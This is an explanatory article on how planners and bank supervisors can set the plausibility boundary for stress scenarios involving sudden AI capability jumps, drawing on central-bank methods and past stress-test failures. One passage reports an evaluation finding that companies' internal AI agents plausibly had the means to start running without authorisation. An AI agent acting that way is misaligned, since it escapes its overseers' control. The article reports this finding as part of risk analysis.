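# How to set the plausibility boundary in stress scenarios for sudden AI capability jumps

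## What makes a stress scenario plausible, and why AI jumps are hard to place

A stress scenario is a set of adverse events that planners use to test whether an institution or a system would cope. The best-known ones come from banking. According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing* page, the Bank tests whether banks, insurers and clearing houses could withstand something as bad as a financial crisis. It runs separate tests for operational disruption such as cyber attacks. Supervisors usually ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". The plausibility boundary separates the scenarios that planners must prepare for from those they may leave out, and it is unusually hard to draw when the shock is a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

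Forecasts can be scored against what happens, but a stress scenario can succeed even if its events never occur, provided the test exposes a weakness that someone could fix. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) describes stress testing as a thought experiment in which a risk manager tries to imagine what might strike a portfolio. It takes three requirements from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. A scenario should be plausible, be severe, and suggest steps that would reduce the risk.

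So a stress scenario can't be rejected just because it is unlikely. But a designer can always make a scenario worse by adding a second failure or doubling the losses, so there has to be a limit.

### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing known about the world rules it out. It is probable, in the everyday sense, if it is more likely than not. Plausible events are a smaller set than possible ones and a larger set than probable ones, but researchers disagree about how to decide which events are plausible. *Defining scenario* (2018) combined published definitions into a shared one, under which a scenario should be possible, plausible and in the form of a story, but need not be probable.

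A scenario can be improbable and still worth preparing for. Suppose a bank depends on one software supplier for its payments, and its engineers put the chance of a week-long failure at 2 percent in any year. A standby system would cost £4 million a year and avert £400 million of losses if the failure happened. It would save 0.02 × £400 million = £8 million a year on average, twice its cost, and would break even at a failure probability of 4/400, or 1 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A planner who excluded every improbable scenario would reject the standby and give up an average net saving of £4 million a year. This calculation also leaves out the risk that a week without payments would put the bank out of business.

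The engineers in that case had a number, but often nobody has one, and a long tradition holds that planners should not invent it. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recounts that scenario practitioners at Shell and at the consultancies SRI International and GBN objected to probabilities for about 35 years. They worried that a probability makes a plausible scenario look like a prediction, and that people then plan for one future when the scenarios were meant to show them several. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, draws on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who graded outcomes by how surprised a person would be if they happened. Degrees of surprise, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to one, so a planner can hold that several incompatible futures would all be unsurprising, and can add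 another without making the rest more surprising.

*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) treats the split between plausibility and probability as partly unproductive and looks for ways to use both. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) give the most usable account in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*. In their view, a plausibility judgement combines how likely the event is with how strong the knowledge behind that estimate is. They say an analyst should state both openly, and give the likelihood as a range where a single figure would be falsely precise.

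The bank can rely on the 2 percent estimate if it comes from forty years of outage records. But if it is one engineer's hunch, the evidence may only support a range of 0.2 to 10 percent. That range includes the 1 percent break-even point, so the bank can't decide whether to prepare from the estimate alone. Most probability estimates for AI jumps rest on similarly thin evidence, so a low estimate is a weak reason to leave a jump out of the stress scenarios.

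### Two ways to get the line wrong

Breuer and colleagues name two pitfalls in designing scenarios: considering implausible ones and neglecting plausible ones.

A far-fetched scenario leaves management with what Breuer and colleagues call an embarrassing decision about whether to react to alarming results from events that hardly anyone believes will happen. Reacting takes money and staff time away from likelier dangers, while ignoring the results teaches the organisation to ignore the next exercise too. Either way, the harm falls mainly on the institution, its owners and its staff, and it shows up in this year's budget.

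Leaving out a scenario that then happens is a different sort of mistake. Breuer and colleagues trace it to a bias towards historical experience, where designers pick from what has already gone wrong. They say hand-picked scenarios can create an "illusion of safety". The institution passes its test and treats the result as evidence that it is safe. The mistake goes unnoticed until the event happens, and then much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the design, such as depositors, customers, other firms that depended on the failed institution, and sometimes taxpayers.

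An institution that sets its own boundary has a reason to set it narrowly, since it pays for all of any excess preparation but bears only part of the losses from a scenario it left out. This is an argument for letting supervisors choose the scenarios, but they are tempted to set the boundary too widely, because they are blamed for omissions while someone else pays for the preparation. Widening the boundary makes under-preparation less likely and over-preparation more likely, and only better knowledge of the risk reduces both errors.

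### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend implied for that date. The trend officials cite most is in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimated in March 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that by early 2026 METR had revised the doubling time to about four months since 2023. It adds that the newest models again beat earlier projections, completing software tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours, at a 50 percent success rate.

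At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year; at four months, it grows eightfold. After twelve months, a planner still using the older rate would expect well under half of the actual horizon. A trend that steepens while planners are still extrapolating the old one therefore has the same effect as a leap on a single day. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' forum in June 2026, "We were surprised this Spring" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She was talking about models that find weaknesses in software, and advised her audience to prepare for more technology surprises.

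A more capable model does not cause harm just by existing. How capable models become, how fast that capability spreads and how much damage it does can each surprise planners separately.

In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a reverse-engineering challenge in under eleven minutes, while a human expert needed about 12 hours. This was a laboratory result, and whether criminals can use anything similar depends on access. Developers limited some of the strongest models of spring 2026 to trusted users. But open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, according to evidence the Bank of England cited in July. The danger to a bank may therefore come when an open-weight model matches a capability that has been publicly known for half a year. Commercial adoption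 can also happen faster than expected. A speech published in March by the euro area's central bank (ECB, 2026) argued that AI may spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies because it runs on computers people already have, and that workers and businesses will have less time to adjust.

Damage also depends on the defenders. AISI's simulated company networks had no active defenders, so a model's success there does not establish that it could reliably break into a well-guarded bank. Damage may even occur without an attacker. Mozilla used frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to search for flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. Firms that rely on software have to test and install such fixes, and a rushed fix can take a service down. When planners combine capability, spread and damage into a single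 "AI shock", they can no longer easily see which assumption made the scenario look far-fetched, and that is usually what they most need to debate.

### Shocks in two directions

"AI shock" also has two nearly opposite meanings in the financial literature. It can mean an upward shock, in which AI advances faster than people expected, or a downward shock, in which AI disappoints and the prices of assets that depended on it fall. Cyber Daily's *AI could disrupt the economy, regardless of whether it booms or crashes* (2026) reported that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo told the ECB's 2026 forum in Sintra, Portugal, that AI would affect financial stability whether it overdelivers or underdelivers.

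The risk in the downward case is financial. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes current valuations as dependent on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI firms. Adrian (2026) adds that chips and data centres may go out of date quickly while the debt that paid for them lasts for years, which is manageable as long as profits hold up. The upward case affects jobs, business models and security. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) described plans to war-game an economy in which AI destroys jobs and firms, and households and companies default on their loans. By November the Bank was warning about both directions in one report. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) highlighted the strain on AI financing if revenue hopes fall and, separately, the open-weight models that make advanced AI more useful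 to malicious actors.

Share prices are a poor guide to which kind of shock has happened, so it is safer to label a shock by what AI did relative to expectations. Early in 2026, new model releases led investors to doubt the business models of software companies, so AI doing better than expected was bad news for those companies' shares. According to an ECB blog post, AI shares could also go through a correction even if the technology turns out to be transformative.

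The plausibility boundary is much easier to set for downward shocks than for upward ones, which have no historical record comparable to that of market falls. A downward shock can also be expressed in familiar units such as share prices. Bank of England staff modelled one in which US shares fall 45 percent over six quarters, and found that its economic effects were within the range of earlier tests that UK banks had come through. Such a fall is plausible because US shares lost about half their value between 2000 and 2002, and more than half between 2007 and 2009.

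### Why existing methods fit AI jumps badly

The method of Breuer and colleagues, like most quantitative stress testing, starts from a distribution of risk factors estimated from historical data, which for interest rates or house prices covers decades. METR's series begins in 2019, each point is a model release, and the estimated slope changed substantially within a year. Seven years of data can support a trend line, but they give very little basis for estimating how far from it a one-in-fifty-year departure would fall, or even for judging whether "one in fifty years" means anything for a technology this young.

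Tests can also saturate, which hides jumps just when a planner would want to see them. The longest task in AISI's main set of cyber tests takes a human 12 hours, so once models complete the longest tasks reliably, the tests can show only that their ability is at least that high. AISI also had two harder simulated attacks on company networks that no model had finished until spring 2026, when recent models finished both. Later models can't score higher on either.

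AI jumps are also hard to place because most planners can't examine the newest models. Companies run agents internally before, or without, releasing them. METR examined some of these agents for a May 2026 report and concluded that they plausibly had the means to start running without authorisation, though not robustly. Planners without this access estimate the trend from public releases, which lag behind the models companies already have, so a gain that built up over months inside a company can look to them like a single jump on launch day.

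The last difficulty is the lack of past disasters to learn from. A bank's modellers can link a fall in output to loan defaults because they have data from many recessions. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-driven payment system failures, so estimates of how much harm a given capability would do rest on judgement, and some of the relevant harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports a consensus among central bankers at Sintra that AI could create problems they "can't even imagine right now". Historical precedent is the usual test for ruling out far-fetched scenarios, but here it would also rule out plausible ones.

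The Bank of England still wants firms to base their cyber planning on severe but plausible scenarios, but it accepts that frontier AI "may move the bar" because faster, larger disruption that hits many firms at once has become more credible. It also warns firms against assuming that the present limits of AI models will last. On this view, a plausibility boundary can become outdated even if no new disaster has occurred.

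Three traditions offer ways to set the plausibility boundary anyway. In central-bank stress tests, supervisors specify a harsh path for the economy and calculate whether banks would stay sound under it. In wargames and tabletop exercises, people play decision-makers facing a scenario, and the organisers must work out what the players will find credible. Red teams play the adversary, or argue the opposing case, and look for weaknesses in a system or plan by trying to exploit them.

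## Drawing the line with a probability distribution

The most exact way to set a plausibility boundary comes from research at central banks. An analyst estimates a probability distribution for the variables that could hurt a bank, then picks a number that limits how far into the tails the test scenarios can go. Breuer and colleagues developed a widely used version. It works well for interest rates and exchange rates, but nearly every step is difficult to apply to AI jumps.

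### Measuring distance from the average

The variables that determine a portfolio's value, such as GDP or an exchange rate, are its risk factors. From past data the analyst estimates the average of each factor and a covariance matrix, which is a table of how much each factor varies and how closely each pair moves together. The method assumes an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and some with fatter tails. A scenario is a list of values, one for each factor, and its plausibility depends on its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

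Maha(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ · Cov⁻¹ · (r − μ)]

r is the scenario, μ is the list of averages, and r − μ is the list of gaps between them. The superscript T turns the column of gaps into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number. Cov⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by it shrinks the gaps in factors that vary a lot and gives less weight to combinations of moves that usually occur together. With only one factor, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario.

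If GDP growth and share prices have a correlation of 0.5, the squared distance for moves of x and y standard deviations is (x² − 2 × 0.5 × xy + y²) / (1 − 0.5²). If both fall by three standard deviations, the squared distance is (9 − 9 + 9) / 0.75 = 12, so the distance is √12, or about 3.46. If GDP growth falls by three standard deviations and share prices rise by three, the squared distance is (9 + 9 + 9) / 0.75 = 36, so the distance is 6.

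The individual moves are the same size in both scenarios. But the two factors are positively correlated, so they tend to move together. Once GDP has collapsed, a fall in share prices is not very surprising, while a share boom would go against the usual pattern. Under a normal distribution, the probability density at the joint fall is about 160,000 times the density at the opposed move. A planner who stopped at a distance of 4 would test the joint fall and leave out the opposed move.

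### Searching for the worst loss

That stopping distance, the threshold k, is the plausibility boundary. The scenarios with Maha(r) ≤ k form an ellipse (or an ellipsoid, with more than two factors) stretched in the direction the factors usually move together. A computer then searches the whole region for the scenario with the lowest expected profit.

Breuer and colleagues tried this on €1 million of loans made in Swiss francs to 100 borrowers whose income was in euros. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000. They first picked a scenario by hand, a 3 percent fall in GDP, 5.42 standard deviations from the average. Although this scenario was extreme, expected profit for the riskier class of borrowers barely moved, to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced a loss of €98,101, more than the capital that regulators required against the loans. In that scenario, a steep rise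 in the franc increased what borrowers owed in euros, and many defaulted.

The result depends heavily on k. With k at 2, the worst case for these borrowers was still a profit of €15,400. At 4 it was a loss of €26,084, and at 6 a loss of €136,000. Within two standard deviations, the bank did worst when the franc weakened, because its interest margin was paid in francs and so was worth less in euros. In more extreme scenarios, it did worst when the franc strengthened. A planner who tested the mild scenario and scaled up the result would have prepared for the wrong event. The method doesn't determine k, so the planner still has to choose it.

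The search also helps in deciding what to do about the risk. At k = 4, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65.3 percent of the worst loss, while GDP and interest rates alone accounted for almost nothing. The remaining third or so came from factors moving together, which testing one factor at a time would miss.

Most scenarios specify only a few factors, so the planner must choose values for the others. Breuer and colleagues prove that the most plausible choice is each factor's expected value given the factors already fixed, rather than its last observed value or long-run average. In the two-factor example, suppose the planner fixes a three-standard-deviation fall in GDP growth and has no view on share prices. Leaving share prices at their average gives a distance of 3.46. Moving them to their expected value, a fall of 1.5 standard deviations, gives a distance of 3, the smallest possible.

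### Why k is not a probability

Earlier researchers set the boundary by probability, for instance by taking the ellipsoid that contains 95 percent of all outcomes. Breuer and colleagues describe a problem with this method, using the example of two risk managers who assess the same bond portfolio. One divides each yield curve into seven maturities and has 150 risk factors, while the other uses fifteen maturities and has 310. Both use a 95 percent ellipsoid, but the second manager finds a maximum loss 1.4 times higher.

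*A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) gives the mathematics behind this. For normally distributed factors, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, and its typical value grows with the number of factors. With more factors, a random outcome has more ways to be unusual, so the ellipsoid must be larger to hold 95 percent of outcomes. Its radius is 2.4 for two factors, 13.4 for 150 and 18.8 for 310, so going from 150 to 310 factors makes the radius 1.4 times as large.

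Fixing k directly removes the problem, because irrelevant factors then have no effect on the maximum loss. However, k no longer corresponds to a fixed probability. With 150 factors, a typical random outcome lies about 12 standard deviations from the average, so a region with k = 4 contains practically none of the probability. k is still easy to interpret for a portfolio whose value moves in proportion to its factors, because the maximum loss is k times the standard deviation of the portfolio's value.

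Turning a distance into a probability also requires an assumption about the tails. Traccucci and colleagues take a scenario in which two investment strategies lose 10 and 20 percent in a year. Under a normal distribution, 88.2 percent of outcomes are no more extreme than this, compared with 68.0 percent under Student's t with two degrees of freedom, which has very fat tails. The gap grows with distance. For the scenario at distance 6 above, the chance of something at least as extreme is one in 66 million under the normal distribution and one in 19 under Student's t.

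An analyst who estimates the covariance matrix from calm years will exclude scenarios that they would include if they used crisis data. In a crisis, factors swing more widely and strategies that seemed independent start to move together. If standard deviations double, every distance halves, and the scenario at distance 6 falls to 3.

### How the ECB rates its own scenarios

ECB economists have applied several such measures to the adverse scenarios in the EU-wide bank stress tests. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) first compares each variable with its history. The average of past mild downturns scores 0 and the worst downturn on record scores 100, so an unemployment peak halfway between the two would score 50. The paper also averages the scores across variables, in one version giving more weight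 to those that do most damage to bank capital. The 2023 and 2025 scenarios were the harshest by these scores. The scale is easy to explain, but it can't show how likely a scenario is, and it needs past episodes of the same kind.

Growth-at-risk also accounts for the state of the economy at the start of the test. The paper estimates how the lower tail of GDP growth depends on current growth and on an index of financial stress built from 13 market indicators. It then compares the scenario's GDP path with the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles of GDP under the stress implied by the scenario. The 2023 and 2025 paths both lay within these lower tails, and the paper treats this as evidence that they were plausible. The 2025 path went deeper into its tail. The tail for 2023 was wider because that test started from the elevated financial risk of 2022, so the same fall in GDP can be more or less plausible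 depending on when the test begins.

The third measure, the divergence metric, covers many variables together. It uses a vector autoregression, a model in which each variable depends on recent values of all the variables plus random shocks. To make the model reproduce an adverse scenario, the analyst has to shift the distribution of those shocks, and the metric measures the size of the shift from the baseline forecast. The paper compares the scale to the bias of a coin. A reading of 0.5 corresponds to a fair coin and means no shift, while a reading near 1 corresponds to one that almost always lands the same way.

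The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, 2021's slightly higher, 2023's about 0.93 and 2025's about 0.90. Figueres and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a "severe, but plausible" scenario. They note that the economists who devised the metric had called a scenario at 0.83 "unlikely but not completely implausible".

For a single shock of d standard deviations, the metric is ½ × [1 + √(1 − e^(−d²/N))], where N is the number of variables times the number of periods. The ECB model has eight variables and twelve quarters for each country, so N is 96. A shock of 3.5 standard deviations then gives a reading of 0.67, and a shock of 10 gives 0.90. A series of 96 adverse shocks of about one standard deviation each also gives 0.90, and resembles a long recession more closely than a single large shock does.

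The formula also has the dimension problem in reverse. If an analyst doubled N to 192 by adding variables that the scenario leaves unchanged, the 10-standard-deviation shock would drop from 0.90 to 0.82 and look milder. The ECB used the same eight variables each time, so its readings can be compared between years, but not with readings from a different model. The 0.8 threshold is a minimum that screens out scenarios that are too mild. There is no corresponding maximum above which a scenario counts as implausible, so a designer who fears going too far can use the metric to rank scenarios but not to decide which ones to rule out.

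### Starting from severity, or from many scenarios

Breuer and colleagues fix plausibility and search for the worst outcome. *A severity function approach to scenario selection* (Mokinski, 2017), a discussion paper from Germany's Bundesbank, reverses this by fixing severity. The user writes a severity function, which turns a whole scenario into one number for how harmful it is, and chooses a level such as 99 percent. The method then picks the most plausible scenario among those so severe that only 1 percent are worse.

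With a normal distribution and a severity function that adds up weighted factors, the two approaches give identical answers, and the severity level links k to a probability. At 99 percent, the chosen scenario always lies 2.33 standard deviations from the average. In the example with GDP growth and share prices, if both do equal harm, each falls by 2.01 standard deviations. Only about one outcome in 3,800 would be more severe than the joint fall of three standard deviations in each.

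Mokinski tested the method on German banks with seven risk factors and data from 1992 to 2016. The severity function gave most weight to a flat or inverted yield curve, which squeezes the margin between what banks earn on long-term loans and pay on short-term funding. The search produced an inverted curve, but also lower unemployment and an economy about 0.8 percent larger than the baseline forecast in 2017 and 2018. Mokinski judged this scenario not very adverse and ran the search again on the condition that GDP would be 6 percent below the baseline after eight quarters. The second scenario combined a deep recession with a flat yield curve, and Mokinski preferred it. But its 99 percent severity level took the recession as given and didn't account for how likely the recession was.

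A third approach simulates thousands of scenarios instead of choosing a single worst one. *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) used a model of 19 euro area economies and about 90 banks, drew shocks from their historical distributions, and calculated bank capital in each simulated future to estimate the probability of any given outcome. Starting from a capital ratio of 15.2 percent at the end of 2022, the chance that the banking system would be below 10 percent was 0.2 percent after one year, 2.8 percent after three and 9 percent after five. The same loss of capital can therefore fall on either side of a plausibility boundary, depending on the horizon. The main cause also changed with the horizon, from a burst of inflation and higher interest rates at one year to long recessions later.

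Aikman and colleagues see two weaknesses in the Mahalanobis distance. It requires a known distribution, which is harder to specify as the number of variables grows, and a statistical distance may have little to do with what policymakers want to protect. Their simulations let policymakers choose the outcomes but still draw the shocks from the past.

### An AI jump as a risk factor

To apply any of these methods to AI, a planner has to express a capability jump as a number with a distribution. One candidate is the yearly surprise in the time horizon, meaning the actual number of doublings minus the number forecast. A planner using METR's older doubling time of seven months would forecast 1.7 doublings in a year (12/7). At the newer doubling time of four months, there would be three, a surprise of 1.3 doublings.

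METR's data so far give roughly seven yearly surprises. If their standard deviation were 0.7 doublings, the surprise would lie 1.8 standard deviations from the trend, which looks unlikely but quite possible. But seven observations give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even if the surprises are normally distributed and independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 1.5 doublings. A surprise this large has a chance of about 1 in 450 in any year at the lower end of that interval, and about 1 in 5 at the upper end. Most of the boundaries a planner might consider lie between those two probabilities.

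The scenario also needs factors other than capability to describe spread and damage, such as the lag of open-weight models, the number of serious software flaws that attackers exploit, payment outages and loan defaults. The covariance matrix then has to include the connection between a capability jump and, say, payment outages. But each entry summarises how two factors moved together in the past. If no jump has yet caused a major outage, the estimated correlation will be close to zero or an accident of the sample, however strong the connection might be in a future attack.

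A correlation wrongly set to zero can make a scenario too mild or exclude one that is plausible. Suppose the planner fixes a jump of three standard deviations and sets the remaining factors to their expected values given that jump, as Breuer and colleagues recommend. With zero correlation, outages and defaults stay at their averages, so the scenario describes a powerful new model in an otherwise ordinary year, and the bank passes. If the planner also specifies a three-standard-deviation rise in outages, the distance is 4.24 with zero correlation, but it would be 3.16 if the true correlation were 0.8. A boundary at k = 4 would then exclude the scenario only because the data did not yet show the correlation.

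The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and Traccucci and colleagues show that this inverse doesn't exist when there are more factors than observations. Seven yearly observations, for example, are too few to calculate the distance over ten factors. Statisticians can fix this with shrinkage, which pulls the estimates towards a simpler pattern until an inverse exists. But for combinations of moves that never occurred in the data, the distance then comes from the pattern the statistician chose.

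A fitted distribution can give probability to events larger than any on record. A normal curve, for example, has no end, so it gives some probability to a fall in share prices twice as large as any in the data. But the distribution covers only factors that somebody has already measured, so it can't add a kind of event that none of them captures. Methods that resample history are more limited still. *MuSE*, an ECB working paper by Brautigam, Figueres and colleagues, describes a scenario generator that builds each simulated future by drawing past trading days at random and adding up their market moves. It can string together many bad days, but no single day can be worse than the worst on record. *MuSE* acknowledges that the data may lack the co-movements a scenario requires. It proposes imposing a chosen correlation or drawing crisis periods more often, but the second remedy works only if a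 suitable crisis has occurred.

### Adding judgement with entropy pooling

Entropy pooling is a more general way to bring in judgement. The method, which Attilio Meucci set out in *Fully Flexible Views* (2010), starts from a set of simulated scenarios, each with a prior probability, usually the same for all. An expert then states a view, which might concern an average, a correlation or the chance of an extreme result. The method then finds new probabilities that satisfy the view while changing the prior ones as little as possible. It measures the change by relative entropy, the sum over all scenarios of f × (log f − log p), where p is a scenario's prior probability and f its new one.

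Suppose a planner has 10,000 simulated years, and 20 of them contain an AI jump that leads to a long payments outage. The prior probability is 0.2 percent, but security experts put it at 5 percent. To match the experts' view, entropy pooling raises the weight of each of the 20 years from 0.01 to 0.25 percent and slightly lowers the weight of the other 9,980. The planner can also accept the experts' view only in part. *Scenario Design for Macro-Financial Stress Testing* (De Meo, 2019) uses a weighted average of the old and new probabilities, so 50 percent confidence in the experts would give 2.6 percent.

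A planner who thinks that past data understate the chance of faster AI progress can raise that probability in the distribution. One who believes that capability and outages are connected can impose a correlation, provided the simulations include enough years in which both are high. Colleagues can also see the expert's number and challenge it. The effect on the chosen scenario may still surprise them. De Meo designed a stress scenario for Italy around the view that the US yield curve would invert, a sign of a coming recession. The scenario was properly adverse with 50 percent confidence in that view, but not with full confidence.

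Entropy pooling cannot satisfy the 5 percent view if none of the 10,000 simulated years contains the event, because it changes only the probabilities of existing simulations. Having only one or two years with the event is nearly as bad, because the entire 5 percent then depends on the details of those simulations.

Later work partly solves this problem. *Fully flexible extreme views* (Meucci, Ardia and Keel) replaces the simulations with a grid of possible values that extends into the far tails, so an extreme value can have a probability even if no simulation reached it. *Incorporating Views on Marginal Distributions in the Calibration of Risk Models* (Dey, Juneja and Murthy, 2014) lets an expert specify the whole shape of a distribution. In its application, the view that a portfolio suffers heavy-tailed losses also fattened the tails of the securities in it. A planner could use either method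 to give AI surprises fatter tails than seven years of data suggest. Someone still has to decide which variables the grid contains and how an attack on a payment system leads to losses at a bank.

For AI scenarios, it makes sense to divide the work as Mokinski did with the recession. The planner specifies the jump and its direct effects by hand, for example a two-week payments outage at several large banks and a given fall in output. An estimated distribution then fills in interest rates, share prices and unemployment, for which there are decades of data. A Mahalanobis distance or a severity level can keep these variables consistent with each other. Any resulting probability applies to the economy's response once the jump has happened, so the planner has to defend the jump itself on other grounds.

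## How supervisors choose scenarios, forwards and backwards

Supervisors mostly set a scenario's severity with rules of thumb drawn from past recessions. The US Federal Reserve publishes its rules, so outsiders can check how it arrived at most of its numbers. The European Central Bank tried working backwards in 2026, fixing the loss and leaving banks to find an event that would cause it.

### The Federal Reserve's rules

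The Fed follows what it calls the recession approach. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), its harshest scenario, "severely adverse", reflects conditions typical of postwar US recessions. Staff first choose a path for unemployment, then add consistent paths for output, incomes and other variables.

Under the Fed's 2019 policy statement, unemployment in the scenario must rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, and to at least 10 percent. Unemployment was 4.5 percent at the end of 2025, so a five-point rise would have reached only 9.5 percent, and the 2026 scenario uses a rise of 5.5 points to meet the 10 percent minimum. From a starting rate of 7 percent, three points would be enough. The rule for house prices requires their ratio to disposable income per person to fall by at least 25 percent, or to its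 low point after the 2007–09 crisis if that is lower. A newer guide requires share prices to fall further in the scenario if they have risen more beforehand.

All three rules make the test harsher in good times. Banks tend to lend freely in a boom, and if the test reflected current optimism, they would need less capital just as risks were building up.

For most other variables, the guides give a range and the Fed chooses within it. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* sets most of them near the upper third of the range. For instance, the gap between mortgage rates and government bond yields may widen by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, and the Fed chose 1.3, two-thirds of the way up. Commercial property prices may fall by 30 to 45 percent, and the Fed chose 39. When new data arrive between the draft and the final version, the Fed normally keeps each variable's peak or trough where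 it was, so that bad news doesn't make the scenario harsher.

The Bank of England's 2025 test described a recession of similar depth with a different cause. A global supply shock pushes up inflation, and interest rates rise to contain it. The Bank called this a "tail risk" scenario, meaning an unlikely and very bad outcome that it was not forecasting.

| | Federal Reserve, 2026 | Bank of England, 2025 |
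|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 8.5% |
| Fall in GDP | 4.6% | 5% |
| Fall in house prices | 30% | 28% |
| Inflation | falls to 1% | rises to 10% |
| Short-term interest rate | falls to 0.1% | rises to 8% |

A scenario can be very severe and still test for the wrong thing. The Fed's scenario also has share prices falling by 58 percent in three quarters, but a bank with many long-term fixed-rate bonds would gain on them, because bond prices rise when interest rates fall. In the British scenario, it would lose on them. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the Fed's test, but the previous year's severely adverse scenario would not have revealed the problem anyway, because it had short-term rates near zero.

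In the foreign part of its scenario, the Fed bases the size of the shock on a past forecasting error. GDP in the euro area, Britain and Japan falls about 7.5 percent below the baseline because in early 2009 it was about that far below the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) April 2008 forecast. This method suits AI better than the others because it requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes, not of disasters.

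The Fed now has less discretion. Its board voted 6–1 in September to seek public comment on the scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). The same article quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, who wants stress tests to be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses, not a formula for capital requirements.

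Appel's objection matters for AI scenarios. Published rules protect banks from arbitrary choices, but they work only for variables that already have a guide. The Fed's scenario contains 28 economic and financial variables, none of which measures a payments outage or a wave of software failures. The policy statement lets the Fed add "salient risks" to the recession, so the Fed could include an AI jump, but it would have to choose the size without a guide.

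### What earlier tests left out

Banks' stress tests before 2008 were mild. The Basel Committee found in 2009 that the scenarios banks considered severe typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. These scenarios also tended to assume short disturbances and to underestimate how far different markets would fall together.

In a 2009 speech, *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, attributed the failure partly to disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has experienced recently. Banks had fitted their models to data from 1998 to 2007, calm years that Haldane called the golden decade. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane calculated that, under a normal distribution,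 a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should occur about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. The models were obviously wrong, but the data from the calm years had given nobody a reason to notice.

Haldane's other explanations had less to do with psychology. Each bank tested itself as if it were alone, so it left out the losses that banks cause each other when they sell the same assets or stop lending to one another. Bank staff also had poor incentives. At a meeting with officials before the crisis, one banker explained that staff had no reason to show management a severe test, because if such a shock came they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

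Tests by public authorities did not do much better. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), by Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, concluded that such tests are ill-suited to giving early warning in calm times and can give policymakers a false sense of security. Iceland is an extreme example. A 2008 IMF assessment reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

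Borio and colleagues rated tests more highly when they were carried out during a crisis, when nobody needs persuading that bad outcomes are possible. The US test of 2009 covered 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Investors believed the results, and confidence in the banks began to recover. Yet even in the middle of a crisis, the harsher of the test's two scenarios was too mild on unemployment, the variable that mattered most to households. It assumed an average rate of 8.9 percent for 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3 percent.

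Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the US mortgage market, had to pass a supervisory test that Congress had largely designed. A 1992 law required their regulator, OFHEO, to base mortgage losses on the worst experience of any region with at least 5 percent of the US population, and to add large moves in interest rates. In July 2008 OFHEO's director still described both companies as adequately capitalised. The government took control of them in September, and the Treasury eventually put about $187 billion into them.

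In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the test's path for house prices was not harsh enough, and that OFHEO had left its model of mortgage defaults unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, even though the mortgage market had changed. Each error on its own led to a large underestimate of losses. The second is more worrying for AI planners, because an unchanged test of a changing technology becomes milder every year even if nobody decides to weaken it.

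Supervisors left out some scenarios for political reasons. The EU's 2010 test covered 91 banks and found only seven short of capital, by €3.5 billion in total. It counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on those they intended to keep until maturity, on the view that no euro area government would default. Including a default was also awkward for European officials because it might have suggested that they expected one. Ireland's banks passed, but within months the country needed an international rescue, largely because of them. In 2012, Greece imposed heavy losses on its bondholders.

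### Why calm periods pull the line inwards

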